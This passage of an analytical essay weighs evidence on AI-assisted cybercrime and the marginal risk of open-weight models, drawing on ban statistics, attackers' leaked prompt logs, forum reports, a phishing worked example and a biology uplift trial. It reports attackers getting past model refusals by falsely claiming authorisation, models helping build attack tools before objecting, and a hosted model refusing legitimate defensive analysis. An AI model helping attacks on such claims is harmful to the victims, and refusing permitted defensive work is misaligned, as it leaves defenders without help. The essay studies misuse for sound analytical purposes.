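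A rate of misuse is the number of accounts that people misuse divided by the number of all accounts. The study supplies neither. Let M be the number of accounts that people used for hacking, d the share of these that Anthropic caught, and s the share of the caught accounts that had enough detail for the study. Then

832 = M × d × s.

M is 1,664 if d × s is 50%, and 83,200 if it is 1%. Even Anthropic can't know d exactly, because it has no list of the accounts it missed.

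Uneven detection can also distort the percentages. Suppose 500 people use Claude to write malware and 500 use it to write phishing emails. If Anthropic caught and banned 60% of the malware writers but only 20% of the phishers, whose requests look more innocent, malware would account for 300 of the 400 bans, or 75%, but only half of the misuse.

The number of accounts also doesn't match the number of people, because the GTG-1002 spies used many accounts at once and resellers let many customers share one. The count leaves out anyone who runs a downloaded model. The 67.3% figure describes only well-documented bans at one company, so it can't be applied to Claude's users or to hackers in general.

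### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Talos, Cisco's security research group, had a source of evidence that didn't depend on a provider noticing the misuse. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep logs of requests on the user's own machine, and some attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the logs showed some people writing malware, others running fraud or spam on a larger scale, and many searching for software vulnerabilities, sometimes for the rewards that companies legitimately offer.

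The models' refusals "did not provide much protection", according to Biasini. Most people who met a refusal got past it by claiming to have permission. Some refusals did hold, as when one model refused to make a fake form for collecting passwords or to run an attack program against a working website without written authorisation. The same user got help with other attacks by claiming to own the target. In another case, a model objected to helping with attacks that flood a website with traffic only after it had helped to build the tools. A Spanish-speaking attacker who met resistance switched to a model without refusals, and his agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

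The models refused harmful requests inconsistently, even within one person's logs, but these individual cases can't show what percentage they refused overall. Biasini told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot", since they also have to help people whose job is to look for security weaknesses (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

Skill made a large difference to the results. Experts used the models to automate the search for previously unknown weaknesses, while beginners built tools that partly worked but could not improve them. One fairly inexperienced user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website without logging in once. This seems to conflict with the weak correlation in Anthropic's study because the two measured different things. Anthropic scored what people tried to do with Claude, whereas Talos could often see how well those attempts had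 worked.

The people who gained most clearly in Talos's cases knew how to run a criminal operation but were weak programmers. A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. He aimed it at 9,180 internet addresses and collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. Another man knew the bulk email business well and left nearly all the programming to a model. The model built a platform for tens of millions of contacts, although much of its work was repairing faults it had introduced.

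Finding AI on a criminal's computer doesn't prove that AI made the crime possible. Talos recovered the files of a Turkish speaker who had secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. He used AI constantly to manage his servers, but the logs don't link his AI use to the mining software.

Talos's sample includes only people careless enough to expose their files. Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, but this is weak evidence of which models criminals prefer, because Talos was studying logs from programs that normally connect to closed models.

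### What criminals say about open models

In June 2026, the security company ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reported a shift on criminal forums towards open-weight models without refusals, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral. Forum members considered these models more predictable and more private, and no provider could cut users off halfway through a task. They still wanted the leading hosted models for difficult work. One seller offered accounts meant for verified security professionals, which have fewer restrictions, at prices that rose from $140 to $600. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were genuine.

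Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) also found forum members of all skill levels exploring models they could run themselves. But people may not use the models they recommend on a forum. Hughes and colleagues studied a much larger collection of posts and found that criminals who adopt AI mostly use ordinary commercial products. Sellers can also misdescribe their tools. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. ReliaQuest quotes forum posts but doesn't count them, so its finding is good evidence of why some criminals like open models but weak evidence of how many use them.

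Talos's logs show that a refusal can annoy people without stopping them. That makes it hard to accept the claim in ReliaQuest's press release, *AI Is Making Existing Cyberattacks Faster, Cheaper and Harder to Detect* (2026), that criminals' complaints about refusals are a sign that defenders "remain a step ahead". ReliaQuest's forum report argues more convincingly that imperfect refusals are still useful if they push criminals towards weaker models. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models improve. Lawfare argued in June 2026 that routine hacking no longer requires a leading model, and that a low-skilled attacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

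### Marginal risk

When Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan had made possible and older tools had not, he was asking about what researchers call marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk that open-weight models create beyond that of closed models and existing technology. In simple terms,

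marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the alternatives.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They used these steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. A study of targeted phishing, for instance, did not consider existing defences or show that open models had added to the risk. They point out that such gaps don't make a study wrong, but a study with these gaps can't establish marginal risk on its own.

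They also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software weaknesses to be low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models. That judgement needs revisiting because it dates from early 2024, before AI agents were breaking into networks. They judged the risk from sexual deepfakes to be considerable, because a fine-tuned model lets people with no skill make pictures of a particular person. A later count found tens of thousands of such models on Civitai, which supports their judgement about deepfakes.

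### A worked example: phishing

The numbers below illustrate the six steps. They are invented, except for the effect of tailoring, which is roughly based on the experiment with 7,700 people described earlier.

1. **Identify the threat.** A small gang with poor English wants office workers to type their passwords into a fake page. It runs a downloaded model on its own computer and sends 10,000 emails.
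2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Without AI, the gang would send everyone the same email, and 3% of those who received it would click.
3. **Account for existing defences.** Spam filters stop 90% of the emails, whoever wrote them. Of the 1,000 that arrive, 30 get a click.
4. **Look for added risk.** The model tailors each email to its reader, which triples the click rate to 9%. The gang now gets 90 clicks, or 60 more than before.
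5. **Consider new defences.** If better filters stop half of the tailored emails that used to arrive, clicks fall to 45, and the increase over the old method is only 15. Employers could also require a physical security key at login, which would make most stolen passwords useless.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Clicks are not stolen money, people may become warier, and the gang might send far more than 10,000 emails.

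Step 4 compares the downloaded model with no AI. But the gang could also use a hosted model, which might well write the emails because each request looks harmless. Suppose the provider closes the gang's account after the model has written half the emails, and the gang sends its old generic message to everyone else. Of the emails that arrive, the 500 tailored ones get 45 clicks and the 500 generic ones get 15.

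| The gang's alternative | Clicks with the alternative | Clicks with the downloaded model | Added by the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic emails without AI | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Hosted model, account closed halfway | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Hosted model, account never closed | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The gang's emails are the same in every row of the table, but the marginal risk ranges from 0 to 60 clicks depending on the baseline. People who disagree about the danger of open models are often using different baselines. Better monitoring of hosted models also raises the marginal risk of open ones, because it leaves criminals with a weaker alternative.

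The example assumes the gang would send the same number of emails without AI, so it leaves out one of AI's main effects, making larger campaigns practical. If a person needed ten minutes to research and write each tailored email, 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, and the gang would never have attempted it by hand.

Comparing each new model only with what is already available can also hide a cumulative rise in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up over successive releases. If ten releases each raised the risk by 7% over the previous level, every one might look acceptable, but the total risk would nearly double (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because other people may fine-tune the model afterwards. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically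 compare models with existing tools.

### A controlled trial with 153 beginners

An experiment can measure uplift more directly by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill with both medical and dangerous uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

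Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively, in a survey. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

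So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, an experiment like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial help. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift for beginners using those models, but it can't rule out a meaningful one.

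The models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. The researchers had switched off the companies' safety classifiers, so the modest result reflects what the models and their users could do rather than successful blocking. The result does not show what beginners could achieve with today's models or with software that automates laboratory work, or how much AI adds for trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It is also weak evidence about hacking, where an agent can carry out the work itself and no manual skill is needed.

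### Old crimes and new offenders

People who favour open models can point out that most misuse speeds up crimes that already existed. ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) states that "AI isn't inventing new attacks." In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached much the same conclusion about cyberattacks. If the methods are old, existing defences still work, as BabidiGhost found when banks' ordinary precautions kept his agent out.

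Defenders also need capable models that will do what they ask. In July 2026, Hugging Face's usual hosted model refused to analyse data from a break-in at the company, an example of what Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls a "safety penalty". A defender with a downloaded model can avoid such refusals and keep sensitive evidence in-house. AI can be very good at defensive work. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the weaknesses planted in real software. But hospitals and power companies have to establish that a tool is reliable before they depend on it, while an attacker can try anything and keep what works.

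The opposing argument is that an old method can still claim new victims if more people are able to use it. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that people with few technical skills had developed ransomware that would once have taken years of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI's contribution to the overall rise in data theft as limited, but adds that some attackers would probably not have acted without it. Both can be true, because a few hundred new offenders would hardly show in global statistics but could badly damage the organisations they attacked. Talos's cases suggest that many of these newcomers will be experienced fraudsters and spammers who previously lacked a programmer.

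Makers also can't recall released weights the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5. This matters most for the first downloadable model to reach a dangerous level of ability, even if a hosted model got there earlier, because a provider can still police a hosted model. If a new open-weight model only equals others already available to download, recalling it would do little, since criminals would still have the others. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so this rule would seldom apply to the releases that most need that testing.
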